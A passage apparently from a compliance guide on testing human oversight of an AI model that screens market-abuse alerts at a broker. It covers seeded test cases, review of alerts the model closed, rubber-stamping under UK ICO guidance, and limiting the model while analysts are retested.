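| Other firms reported trading that produced no alert at the broker | Data are missing or the thresholds are wrong | Fix the fault and run past trades through the corrected system |
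| A drill takes longer than the broker's own limit | The person on duty lacks authority or training, or the control is faulty | Fix the cause and repeat the drill within a month |

A poor result also casts doubt on past decisions. Suppose the analysts miss 20 of the 46 seeds, and the model's reason in most of those cases was "registered market maker". If the broker closed 7,200 alerts for that reason last year, reviewing them all would take 1,440 hours. The broker could start with clients whose large orders almost never filled, which software can identify. If that leaves 300 alerts, reviewing them would take 60 hours.

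If reviewers also approve most of the seeded wrong suspensions, a UK broker would probably have to treat its suspensions of private investors as solely automated decisions and give those clients the safeguards described earlier. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a hiring manager who rubber-stamps an AI system's rejections, and it treats those decisions as solely automated.

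While the broker fixes the problem, it should limit the model to ranking alerts and placing temporary holds, and have an analyst write the case for any suspension without seeing the model's score. The broker can restore the model's other functions when its analysts pass a new test with seeds they haven't seen.
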